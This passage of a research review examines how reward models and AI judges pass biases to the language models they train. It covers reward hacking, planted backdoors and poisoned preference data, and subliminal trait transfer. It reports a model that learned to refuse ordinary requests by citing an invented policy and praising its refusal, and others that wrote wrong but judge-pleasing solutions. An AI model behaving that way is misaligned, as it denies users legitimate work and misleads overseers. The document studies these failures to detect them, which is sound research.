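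Yano and colleagues then used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. The rise and fall is therefore a realistic risk, but not certain. The smooth curves from 2022 average over many prompts, and the answers to some of those prompts may have improved throughout while the answers to others got worse.

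### Reasoning judges and a learned refusal

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the reference-judge design with newer models. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 scored answers to train judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and were then trained further by reinforcement learning.

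They then trained three language models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using one judge's score as the only reward. The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the reference on a fixed test (100 is perfect agreement) and how the reference score changed during training.

| Judge | Agreement with reference | Reference score in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
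| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the reference | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the reference | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the reference | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to falling scores, while a much smaller one with lower agreement led to high scores. Most models trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum of 9 from their own judge. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented the decline. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented it.

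A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with a reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests, even though the reference scores would usually be read as showing that the reasoning judges had solved the problem. Those scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of the model's answers and found that it consistently declined the task, cited an invented usage policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for, and praised its own refusal as correct. When one user asked for an essay on which personal habits to change, the reference judge took the invented policy to be real and judged that the refusal deserved a high score.

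The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the reference judge still failed to detect it. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored 39.1% on a set of hard prompts, and the two Qwen models trained the same way did not do as well. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sets, partly by adding requirements to the user's request and then meeting them in its own answer.

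The reference score rose this far only when the reasoning judges imitated the reference judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that such detailed supervision is valuable. It could also mean that the judges inherited the reference judge's blind spots, so both overrated the same answers. In either case, the high reference score was no evidence of quality. Counting refusals of harmless requests would have exposed the problem immediately.

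The experiment also adds evidence on how judges treat refusals. In Pasch's comparison of judges with users, GPT-4o was too lenient toward ethical refusals but still preferred ordinary answers. In this experiment, the judges' instructions prioritized following the user's request, so a bare refusal should have scored badly. The refusals probably scored well because they cited an invented policy. A judge that sees only the request and the answer can't check whether the policy exists, and if it did, refusing might be right. So a judge that isn't biased toward bare refusals may still reward refusals that come with a convincing excuse.

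### What a few rounds of selection could find

The Llama model needed hundreds of steps to reach this strategy. By step 700, its judge had scored at least 700,000 answers. If one in a million of the starting model's answers used the complete strategy, a filtering round with four answers to each of 10,000 prompts would have only a 4% chance of including even one. Reinforcement learning probably built the strategy up in stages, with each element raising the score a little. A long filtering loop might do the same, but a few rounds would seldom be enough.

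Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much the starting model's habits matter. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with language models as judges. The judges wrongly accepted certain empty or formulaic answers. Before training, the researchers multiplied how often the model wrote each kind of answer by how often the judge accepted it. They call the product "exposure", and it is the numerator p(y) × a(y) from the formula for one round of selection.

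The model almost never wrote such answers on its own (19 of 174,760 samples), and it did not learn to exploit the judge in three training runs of 300 steps from this starting point. Lyu and colleagues therefore added examples to the model's fine-tuning data before the other 33 runs. The model exploited the judge in 12 of those runs, and each time it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in only 6 of the 12.

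Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO gives a rewarded answer a large weight when most others in its group fail. Filtering doesn't weight answers this way, but it has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are empty, and the judge accepts 60% of those, every correct answer, and nothing else. Empty answers then make up 1.6% of the accepted data on problems the model solves 76% of the time, and 6.6% on problems it solves 17% of the time.

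In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. Wang knew the correct answers, so the experiment needed no reference judge. The models learned to write fluent but wrong solutions that the judges accepted. In one, every step was right except the final sum.

Across 12 pairings of a model and a judge, no model's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 percentage points, and with weak judges it fell sharply. In the worst case, accuracy dropped from 33% to 2% while the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 62% to nearly all. With the strongest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy stayed about level. As a control, Wang ran the same training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger trained model gained 5.4 points,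 so the judges were the reason it had not improved with them. The smaller one still showed no clear gain, so its flat accuracy with the better judges may have had another cause.

These failures began early. Within 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pairing, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. At 64 answers per step, that is about 800 to 3,200 answers, fewer than many filtering loops sample in one round. Filtering would probably change a model more slowly, but it would have the same wrong answers to choose from.

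Some models, such as Llama-3-8B, also give plain evasive refusals often enough that a biased judge could make them more frequent in the first round.

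## Experiments that plant a known bias

Researchers who plant a bias in a judge know which bias to look for in the model it trains. With an ordinary judge, they have to work out afterwards which of its errors distorted the model, and they may miss some. To plant a bias, they choose a trait unrelated to quality, such as bold type or a particular word, and make the judge prefer it. They then train two copies of a model in the same way, using two judges that differ only in this preference. Any difference in how often the copies show the trait is bias imported from the judge, and researchers can measure it by counting, without a trusted judge.

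Experimenters can also plant the trait in the model by making it more common in the model's good answers than in its bad ones. This tests whether training on judge-approved answers can spread the trait even when the judge doesn't favour it.

### A bias planted in the judge

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example with bold text or a list from UltraFeedback, a public set of answers rated by GPT-4. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in format, marked the formatted answer as better, and trained reward models on the mixture. To measure the bias, they had each reward model choose between answers that again differed only in format.

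| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses a list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest dose in the table is at most about 500 pairs. So few were probably enough because only the format could explain which answer was better, and no other example in the data contradicted that pattern. The test used 200 pairs per format, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 57.5% in the first row is only weak evidence that the unaltered judge favored bold text.

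Zhang et al. tested best-of-n with a judge trained on both kinds of planted pair. This judge chose bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. As n grew, the share of winning answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These shifts are small for such a strong preference. If every prompt had the same 42.8% chance of a bold answer, best-of-2 alone would have raised the share to 59%. The model probably used bold text nearly always on some prompts and never on others, so the judge rarely had both bold and plain answers to choose from. Differences in content would also have outweighed format in some comparisons. The unaltered judge raised both shares too, so the planted pairs explain only part of the increase.

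Training had larger effects. Zhang and colleagues took a Llama 3 model that rarely used bold text and trained it in three ways with the same judge.

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round on all the prompts | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds on a third of the prompts each | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

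Both DPO runs used the same number of prompts. After its first round, the three-round model was about as biased as the model trained on all the prompts at once, so the rest of the increase in bias came from having the judge score the updated model's answers. Filtering would probably have increased the bias more slowly. If fine-tuning exactly reproduced the share of bold answers in the training data, and every prompt had the same chance of a bold answer, three rounds of best-of-5 with an 83% preference for bold would raise the share of bold answers from 0.4% to about 10%.

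Zhang et al. also report figures for two public models that other developers trained from the same starting point, using judges with no planted bias. The one trained with repeated DPO used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, and the one trained with PPO used it in 7.9%. Ordinary judges can evidently increase bold text just as much, so the increases in the table can't all be attributed to the planted pairs.

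### Filtering with a planted bias

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) came closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning and had better controls. Three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters recommended one of two jobs to a person. Women made up at least 90% of the workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Only the person's name and pronouns indicated a gender. Gaebler et al. made several sets of preference labels for the answers, reversing a larger fraction of the labels that went against the stereotype in each successive set. They trained a reward model on each set, used it to pick the best answer to every prompt from a fixed pool, and fine-tuned the language model on those answers.

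The more labels were reversed, the more often the trained models recommended the stereotypical job. The runs differed only in the judge, so the increase in bias came from the judge. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data.

A different kind of judge largely prevented it. This judge scored answers on 89 separate behaviours and added up the scores, using weights learned from the same labels. One behaviour was treating people differently because of their gender, but no score showed which gender an answer favoured. The judge therefore had almost no way to learn the stereotype, and the trained models hardly changed.

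Gaebler and colleagues also planted preferences by setting some of this judge's weights by hand. When they rewarded conservative arguments and penalized liberal ones, all three models gave more conservative answers, even on political topics that were not in the training data. A judge's bias can therefore affect answers to questions it never scored, which the formula for one round of selection does not account for. However, the experiments had only one round, and the researchers generated candidate answers that varied in the behaviours being studied. A model's ordinary samples would often vary less, giving the judge less to select from.

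The most direct evidence on repeated rounds comes from *Best-of-Venom*, in which Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, by tampering with public preference data. In each round, an 11-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the altered data picked the best, and the first model was trained on those picks. After three rounds, the planted opinion appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked answers for 18 of the 24 combinations of subject, opinion and dataset, including ten where it appeared in at least 95%. In five other combinations, it stayed at 3% or below.

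The top-ranked answer is the one the biased judge likes best, so these figures overstate how often a typical answer contained the opinion. If the judge always prefers answers with the opinion and 9% of samples contain it, the top-ranked of 32 candidates would contain it 95% of the time. The growth from round to round is better evidence that the model itself had changed.

Baumgärtner et al. had also put examples of the planted opinion into the model's first fine-tuning data, so that some of its answers would contain the opinion and the judge could select them. Every attack succeeded when the opinion appeared in more than 5.3% of the model's samples before selection. Given the same answers, a reward model trained on clean data seldom picked one with the opinion unless most of them contained it, so the planted preference mattered too.

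A trained model can end up less biased than its judge. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), reward models scored a planted kind of answer 0.48 to 0.53 higher when a document contained a trigger. After reinforcement learning, the corresponding bias in the language model was about 0.08 to 0.12, or 17% to 23% as large. A penalty for moving away from the starting model probably limited the bias. The ratio depends on the strength of that penalty and the length of training, so it doesn't apply generally.

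### A bias planted in the model's good answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee planted a keyword in the model and left the judge unchanged. They had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answer to everyday requests. The good answers were accurate and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the bad ones gave harmful advice without using the word. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on both, so that it would write either kind when a request contained the phrase "can you". The model then used the keyword in 42% of its answers to such requests and 12% of its answers to others.

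GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers formed a training pair for a reward model. In 41.2% of pairs, only the higher-ranked answer contained the keyword, while in 0.1% only the lower-ranked one did. Twenty human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time. The reward model learned only from GPT-4.1's rankings, yet in similar pairs it preferred the answer with the keyword 77% of the time. A judge trained on another judge's choices can therefore acquire a bias opposite to the first judge's.

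Best-of-16 with this reward model raised the keyword rate from 20% to 60%, while PPO and DPO raised it to nearly 100%. The answers also improved, since the harmful ones disappeared. In a second version of the experiment, Hahm et al. left out the trigger phrase and trained the model to write both kinds of answer to any request. Best-of-16 then raised the keyword rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. With a Llama model, the rate rose from 24.4% to 78.2%. Best-of-n also made nine other planted traits more common, including praise for militarism, promotion of Nike and a wish to avoid being switched off.

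The keyword spread even under judges biased against it. Hahm et al. tested four outside reward models, none of them trained on the altered model's answers. In pairs with similar content, they chose the answer with the keyword only 13% to 30% of the time. Yet the keyword became more common with all four as n grew, because the answers containing it were much better. Skywork, for example, gave the altered model's answers an average score of −6.3 with the keyword and −37.4 without it. An audit with edited pairs would have wrongly predicted that the keyword would become less common.

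Even when the keyword answers were only slightly less harmful than the others, best-of-16 with a reward model trained on rankings of the new answers raised the keyword's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. When both kinds of answers were about equally good, the keyword did not become more common. This helps explain why the clean reward model in *Best-of-Venom* seldom picked the planted opinions, which presumably brought no comparable gain in quality.

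### Comparing the results with the formula

The version without a trigger is a good test of the statistics of selection, because the model used the keyword about equally often on both kinds of request. The keyword appeared in 45.4% of single samples and 65.0% of best-of-2 selections, a rise of 19.6 points. The covariance formula gives this rise as the trait's variance (0.454 × 0.546 = 0.248) times the difference in acceptance rates between answers with and without the keyword, divided by the average acceptance rate of 0.5. The difference must therefore have been about 40 points, with 72% of keyword answers and 32% of the others winning. When an answer with the keyword competed against one without it, the keyword answer must have won about 90% of the time.

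Any best-of-2 result would satisfy the formula, so the test is whether the same preference predicts the results at larger n. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread, winning 90% of contests means that keyword answers score about 1.8 standard deviations higher on average.

| Candidates | Keyword rate observed | Keyword rate predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 81.6% | 82% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 92% |
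| 16 | 97.2% | 96% |

The version with the trigger behaves differently. The reward model gave keyword answers an average score of 6.57 and other answers −1.91, with little overlap, so a keyword answer should almost always have won. If every prompt had the same 20% chance of producing one, best-of-16 would have raised the keyword rate from 20% to 97%. The rate rose only to 60%, probably because many prompts almost never produced the keyword. For example, the same rise would occur if 40% of prompts never produced it and the rest did a third of the time. A prediction based on the overall rate would have overestimated the rise by almost a factor of two.

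### Ordinary models under the biased judge

In the main experiment, both the model and the reward model carried the bias. To separate them, Hahm et al. fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on general conversations. In these models, the keyword was not associated with quality. When one of the outside reward models picked the best of n answers from them, increasing n from 4 to 16 made the keyword slightly rarer. The researchers then trained new reward models on the biased pairs from the main experiment and used them for PPO.

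The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the Llama model, measured at the point in training where each gave its best answers. These increases came from the judge alone, and were much smaller than the rise to nearly 100% when the model was biased too. If the rates come from the same 500 test prompts as the main results, the increase for Llama could be partly chance. A PPO run with an unbiased judge would have made both increases easier to interpret.

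Hahm et al. also mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset. Best-of-n began to raise the keyword rate when these pairs made up 5% of the data. Zhang and colleagues needed less than 1%, but their pairs differed only in format. When one answer in a pair is also far safer and more accurate, a reward model can learn to prefer it without relying on the keyword, so each such pair probably teaches less about the keyword.

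### Attempts to remove the planted keyword

Hahm et al. tested three kinds of reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features. InfoRM is trained to discard information about an answer that doesn't help predict people's preferences. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds training pairs that include answers to other prompts, so that features unrelated to the question become less useful for telling good answers from bad.

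| Reward model | Prefers the keyword in similar pairs | Highest keyword rate under PPO | Best win rate against the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WARM | 96.8% | about 100% | over 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

InfoRM and RRM slowed the keyword's spread, but the answers also improved much less. InfoRM even preferred the keyword more strongly than the ordinary reward model, which chose it 77% of the time. So the keyword probably spread more slowly because the model was learning more slowly in general. Under best-of-n, all three reward models raised the keyword rate.

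InfoRM failed to discard the keyword because the keyword did predict which answer GPT-4.1 preferred. Averaging reward models also failed, because it can't remove a bias that they all learned from the same data.

Retraining the judge, the basis of iterative RLHF, had mixed results. In each of five iterations, Hahm et al. sampled answers from the best model so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the new pairs to the old ones and trained a new reward model. They then restarted PPO from the original model. Pairs in which only the better answer had the keyword fell from 41% of the data to 17%, while pairs in which both had it rose from 3% to 65%. That is why the keyword spread much more slowly by the fifth iteration, but quality also improved more slowly.

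The experiment's design may partly explain this trade-off. The starting model had learned to write good answers with the keyword and bad answers without it, so a judge selecting for quality had few good keyword-free answers to reward. An ordinary model usually writes some good answers without the unwanted trait, and a better judge could pick those.

Hahm et al. had some success detecting the problem. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and checked whether the model's internal representations of the answers fell into two separate groups, one with higher rewards. The method flagged 50 prompts for the altered model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", but fewer than half of the flagged prompts contained the trigger.

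### Fine-tuning directly on altered answers

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted the traits directly in the training answers. They took 50 questions with highly rated answers and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to include features that might sway a judge, such as padding, visible reasoning or an appeal to authority. GPT-4o also scored the rewrites and revised any that scored below 9 out of 10. Gao et al. then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either the original or the rewritten answers and had two judges score the resulting models' answers to 92 new questions.

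| Training data | GPT-4o's score | JudgeLM's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 original answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 rewritten answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 50 original answers and 1,000 general ones | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 50 rewritten answers and 1,000 general ones | 8.79 | 7.99 |

GPT-4o clearly preferred the model trained on the original answers, even though it had approved the rewrites. JudgeLM, an open model trained for grading, slightly preferred the model trained on the rewrites, and it also did so with training sets of 10 and 30 answers. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, both judges preferred the model trained on the original answers. Adding 1,000 general examples to both training sets erased GPT-4o's preference for the model trained on the original answers, while JudgeLM's slight preference for the model trained on the rewrites stayed about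 the same.

The design resembles the last step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, since the model learns from high-scoring answers. But the experiment measured only how highly the judges scored the trained model's answers. Gao et al. say the model learned to imitate the altered answers, but they don't report how often its own answers contained the planted features. A lower score from GPT-4o could mean the model had learned to pad its answers, or just that the altered answers were worse examples to learn from.

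The experiment also left out selection. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and revised them until they passed, so every one was supposed to contain a planted feature. In a real filtering loop, only some of the accepted answers would have one. The experiment also had only one round, so the results can't show amplification.

### Biases that nobody planted

Experiments with planted biases show that a model can pick up its judge's biases, but the experimenters choose how strong those biases are. We can't infer how an ordinary reward model would behave from one that picks bold text 88% of the time after training on some altered data. The planted traits are also easy to count and easy for a model to produce. Evasiveness is harder to identify, and some traits, such as the animal preferences that models can pass on through unrelated text, leave no visible sign.

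The correlation between keyword and quality in *Alignment Tampering* was artificial too. Hahm et al. say it is still an open question whether ordinary training produces anything similar. They cite two hints that it might: reward models trained to prefer truthful statements can show a political bias, and some models trained with reinforcement learning tend more strongly towards goals such as acquiring resources. Neither finding shows that selection for quality caused the unwanted trait.

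Researchers can also change a bias the judge already has. Gaebler and colleagues fitted their 89-behaviour judge to rankings by Gemma 3 12B, which was instructed to follow a constitution that discourages sycophancy. The fitted judge still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was close to zero when Qwen3 14B did the ranking and negative when GPT-OSS 20B did, so the bias depended on the ranking model.

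Gaebler et al. measured sycophancy in the trained models by asking them to rate the same text after a user said they liked or disliked it. Penalizing sycophancy in the judge made the two ratings more alike for all three models, including on types of text they hadn't trained on. But a penalty does more than remove the judge's original preference, and can also reduce sycophancy the model had before any selection. To isolate the effect of Gemma's bias, one would compare a model trained under the fitted judge with one trained under the same judge with its sycophancy weight set to zero.

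## Experiments on traits carried by answers that look clean

A developer who reads the accepted answers can notice most of the planted traits described so far, such as bold text, a repeated keyword or praise for Coca-Cola. A judge that passes on a trait through answers that look fine to a reader would be harder to catch. Researchers have looked for this effect in lists of numbers chosen by a judge with a favourite animal, and in correct solutions with unwanted reasoning behind them.

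### Traits in lists of numbers

The first kind of test builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, an experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves owls and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. The experimenter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tunes a student model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

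How often a student picks up the teacher's trait depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with all its weights trained named the cat 3% of the time. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. A student trained this way, with the smallest possible add-on, named the cat 87% of the time.

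Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect exists only because of LoRA and is strongest with medium-sized LoRA add-ons. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each add-on size and found that the effect weakens as the add-on grows. They also restored it in large add-ons by penalising big changes to the weights or by adding more unique data, so LoRA itself is probably not the cause.

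The effect can also weaken without the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in training. In one test by Nief and colleagues, 50.4% of a student's answers named the wolf when that prompt was present. With no system prompt, 12.9% did, not far above the 8.9% from before training. The effect also occurs with training data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight of its new tasks, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it with written-out solutions to mathematics problems, though the effect varied by model and animal.

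### A judge that only chooses

In these experiments the teacher writes the training text, whereas in rejection-sampling fine-tuning the model usually writes its own and the judge only chooses which answers to keep. Choosing one list out of five conveys at most 2.3 bits of information, while a list written by a teacher can convey hundreds of bits.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether the choice is enough. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B, had no instruction about animals and wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, which they told to love cats, lions or pandas. The judge did not state an opinion of the lists. Each list's score was

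score = log P(list | told to love cats) − log P(list | no such instruction)

where P is the probability that the judge would write that list itself. A list scores highly if the instruction makes the judge more likely to write it.

Magistrali et al. fine-tuned one copy of the student on the highest-scoring list for each prompt and another on the lowest-scoring list. They also used DPO to train one model to prefer the highest-scoring list and another to prefer the lowest-scoring one. The table shows how much more the first model of each pair favoured the judge's animal in multiple-choice questions than the second did, on the paper's scale. The last column shows ordinary subliminal learning, measured against a control model.

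| Judge's favourite | Fine-tuning on the picks | DPO | Teacher writes the lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1.22 | 13.34 | 6.52 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 13.24 | 1.40 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.36 | 4.64 |

For cats, fine-tuning on the picks had less than a tenth of the effect of DPO. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, since the DPO runs used up to 30,000 examples and the fine-tuning runs used up to 10,000. DPO also learns from the lowest-scoring list, which fine-tuning never uses.

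Even the small figures in the first column overstate how much of the judge's preference the models picked up, because they compare training on the lists the judge ranked highest with training on those it ranked lowest. Compared with the control, the models trained on the highest-ranked lists gained 0.90 for cats, 1.98 for lions and 1.04 for pandas. The control was trained on the lists the judge rated most probable when it had no instruction about animals, rather than on random lists.

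The best evidence that the judge caused the change is that, for all three animals, training on the judge's picks raised the preference and training on the lowest-scoring lists reduced it. But each figure compares single training runs, and the reported margins of error cover only variation across the 50 wordings of the question. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that training on a neutral teacher's text can also shift a student's animal preferences unexpectedly, so some of these differences could be chance.

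Magistrali and colleagues then had the trained models write new lists for a second round. With fine-tuning, the gap between the two models grew to 1.92 for cats, 3.72 for lions and 1.92 for pandas, which they interpret as amplification. However, much of the growth came from the models trained on the lowest-scoring lists, which no developer would train on. The difference between the model trained on the judge's picks and the control barely changed for cats, from 0.90 to 0.89, but rose from 1.98 to 2.56 for lions and from 1.04 to 1.45 for pandas. With DPO, the gap between the two models shrank for every animal, falling from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats.

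### Why choosing can work at all

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the same score. An instruction such as "you love cats" makes a model slightly more or less likely to write almost any text, even a list of numbers. Training the model on a text that the instruction makes more likely moves it slightly toward behaving as if it had been given the instruction. One such text has no noticeable effect, but if a judge selects thousands of them, their small effects add up because they all move the model in the same direction.

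Suppose each list pushes the student toward or away from cats by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and selection shifts the average push by 0.05. Over 10,000 lists, the shifts add up to 500, while the random parts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 100 in either direction. A reader who examined one list, or even a hundred, couldn't reliably tell the shift from chance.

The method also works on real text. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes subsets of ordinary preference data that made models trained on them reply in a language absent from the data, or take on a different persona. The same subset worked on models with different architectures. Aden-Ali et al. expect selection to be less effective on plain fine-tuning data than on the preference pairs used in those experiments, since fine-tuning answers are often less varied and all push the model toward some other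 behaviour as well. That fits the weaker results in the first column of the table.

These findings depend on a score that isolates the effect of the instruction, whereas an ordinary judge reads the answers and states a verdict. When Magistrali and colleagues asked a judge that had only the instruction which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences" and trained with DPO on the replies, the effect was mostly the reverse of what they were looking for. The model trained on the judge's choices should have favoured the target animal more than the model trained on the reversed choices, but it did so on none of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge that had the instruction and had also acquired the preference through training did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%) but not for cats (2%). Magistrali and colleagues call this weaker transmission, but it is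 hard to see any transmission from the judge that had only the instruction.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

Subtracting the neutral score removes the part of a list's score that the judge would have given anyway. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that this would discard 96% to 99.6% of their judges' effect. They kept the full score, so the judge's preference for an animal competed with all its other preferences.

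The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. Under the rules, the lists could not include the names of the animals. The judge was the student's base model, and a list's score was again the probability that the judge would write it. Training used GRPO for 80 steps, with eight lists per prompt and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

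A student changes during GRPO for many reasons unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi ran every experiment in pairs. Two copies of a student started with the same weights and prompts, but one had a judge that preferred sloths, for example, and the other had a judge that preferred lemurs. They measured transfer as half the difference between the two copies' changes in preference.

The experiment crossed two students, two kinds of list, six pairs of animals and two ways of giving the judge its favourite (an instruction or fine-tuning), for 48 combinations. Two were excluded because the student wrote too few valid lists. The experiment established transfer in 17 of the other 46, using a threshold at which about one finding in twenty should be false. In all 17, the students shifted toward the judge's favourite.

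The effects were small. The ratio of the two animal names' probabilities typically differed by about 6% between the two copies, and by about 18% in the largest case. Kim and Choi also sampled answers to direct questions in twelve combinations. The students' choice of animal shifted in two of them, but neither shift was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### Four places where transfer can stop

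Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, which they call emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

Emission means that the judge's favourite animal affects its scores. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, judges preferred larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but the preference was unrelated to the real animal's size. Much of this seems to come from the animal's name being in the prompt. When the instruction said that the judge hated the animal, most of the number preferences stayed the same. Transfer still occurred in three of six combinations, compared with five of six when the instruction said that the judge loved the animal.

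Absorption depends on the student as well. The lists that the judge favours must be ones that, once learned, also raise the student's preference for the animal. To a first approximation, one training step changes the difference between the two copies in proportion to

covariance of d and k

where d is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for a list, and k measures how much more likely the list becomes when the student moves toward the animal. This has the same form as the Price equation for one round of filtering. In that equation the trait is something an auditor can observe in the answers. Here k takes its place, so a list can contribute to a trait without showing it.

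Of the 46 combinations, 45 passed the emission stage, so the differences between combinations arose later. In the 35 combinations where Kim and Choi could average over eight versions of each judge, absorption correlated with later transfer (r = 0.49).

In the transfer stage, these pushes add up over the 80 steps. The student's lists change as it learns, and in some runs the push reversed direction. The behaviour stage concerns whether the change reaches words the student would say. In one combination with sloths and lemurs, the preference grew in the test sentences but not for the capitalised name that would begin a direct answer, and the student's choices stayed the same.

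To test whether the judges' disagreement caused the transfer, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and gave both students the average score. In the two combinations they tried, the students learned the format and changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

Keeping only the order of the eight scores and discarding the distances between them did not detectably change transfer. Best-of-n filtering also uses only the order. In the two combinations, the judges' disagreement made up a few per cent of the variance in the scores. If it makes up 4%, its correlation with the score is 0.2, and by the rule for jointly normal traits, best-of-8 would shift the selected lists by about 0.28 standard deviations in whatever features the two judges disagree about. So a filter would pass on some of the signal, but it is an open question whether a student fine-tuned on the selected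 lists would absorb it.

### Judges built on other models

Transfer was not established for any combination when the judge was the other small model instead of the student's own, or in any of 16 tests with larger judges (8 billion parameters), half of them from the student's own model family. These larger judges still expressed the trait, but in other lists. On the same lists, the difference between a sloth-loving and a lemur-loving judge correlated at most 0.12 with the corresponding difference for the student's own base model.

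Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none, especially when the effects are this small. Other forms of subliminal learning do transfer between models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this can happen when the training prompts cover a broad range of topics, and number lists are very narrow.

Kim and Choi repeated the main experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, paired with judges that favored polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students again wrote only meaningless words or numbers. After 80 steps, six of twelve combinations showed transfer, but in two of those the student had moved away from what its judge favored. In one, the student whose judge favored rudeness ended up leaning more toward politeness than its twin. Measurements of absorption before training had correctly predicted no effect in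 three combinations and the initial direction of movement in the other nine.

Kim and Choi present this as a safety risk because the dispositions reached the students' answers. Those answers were set phrases about the student itself, such as "I am harsh", and Kim and Choi measured the probability the student assigned to them. On forced choices, the probabilities implied a shift of at most one percentage point. They did not test whether any student became ruder to users.

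### A filter that sees only the outcome

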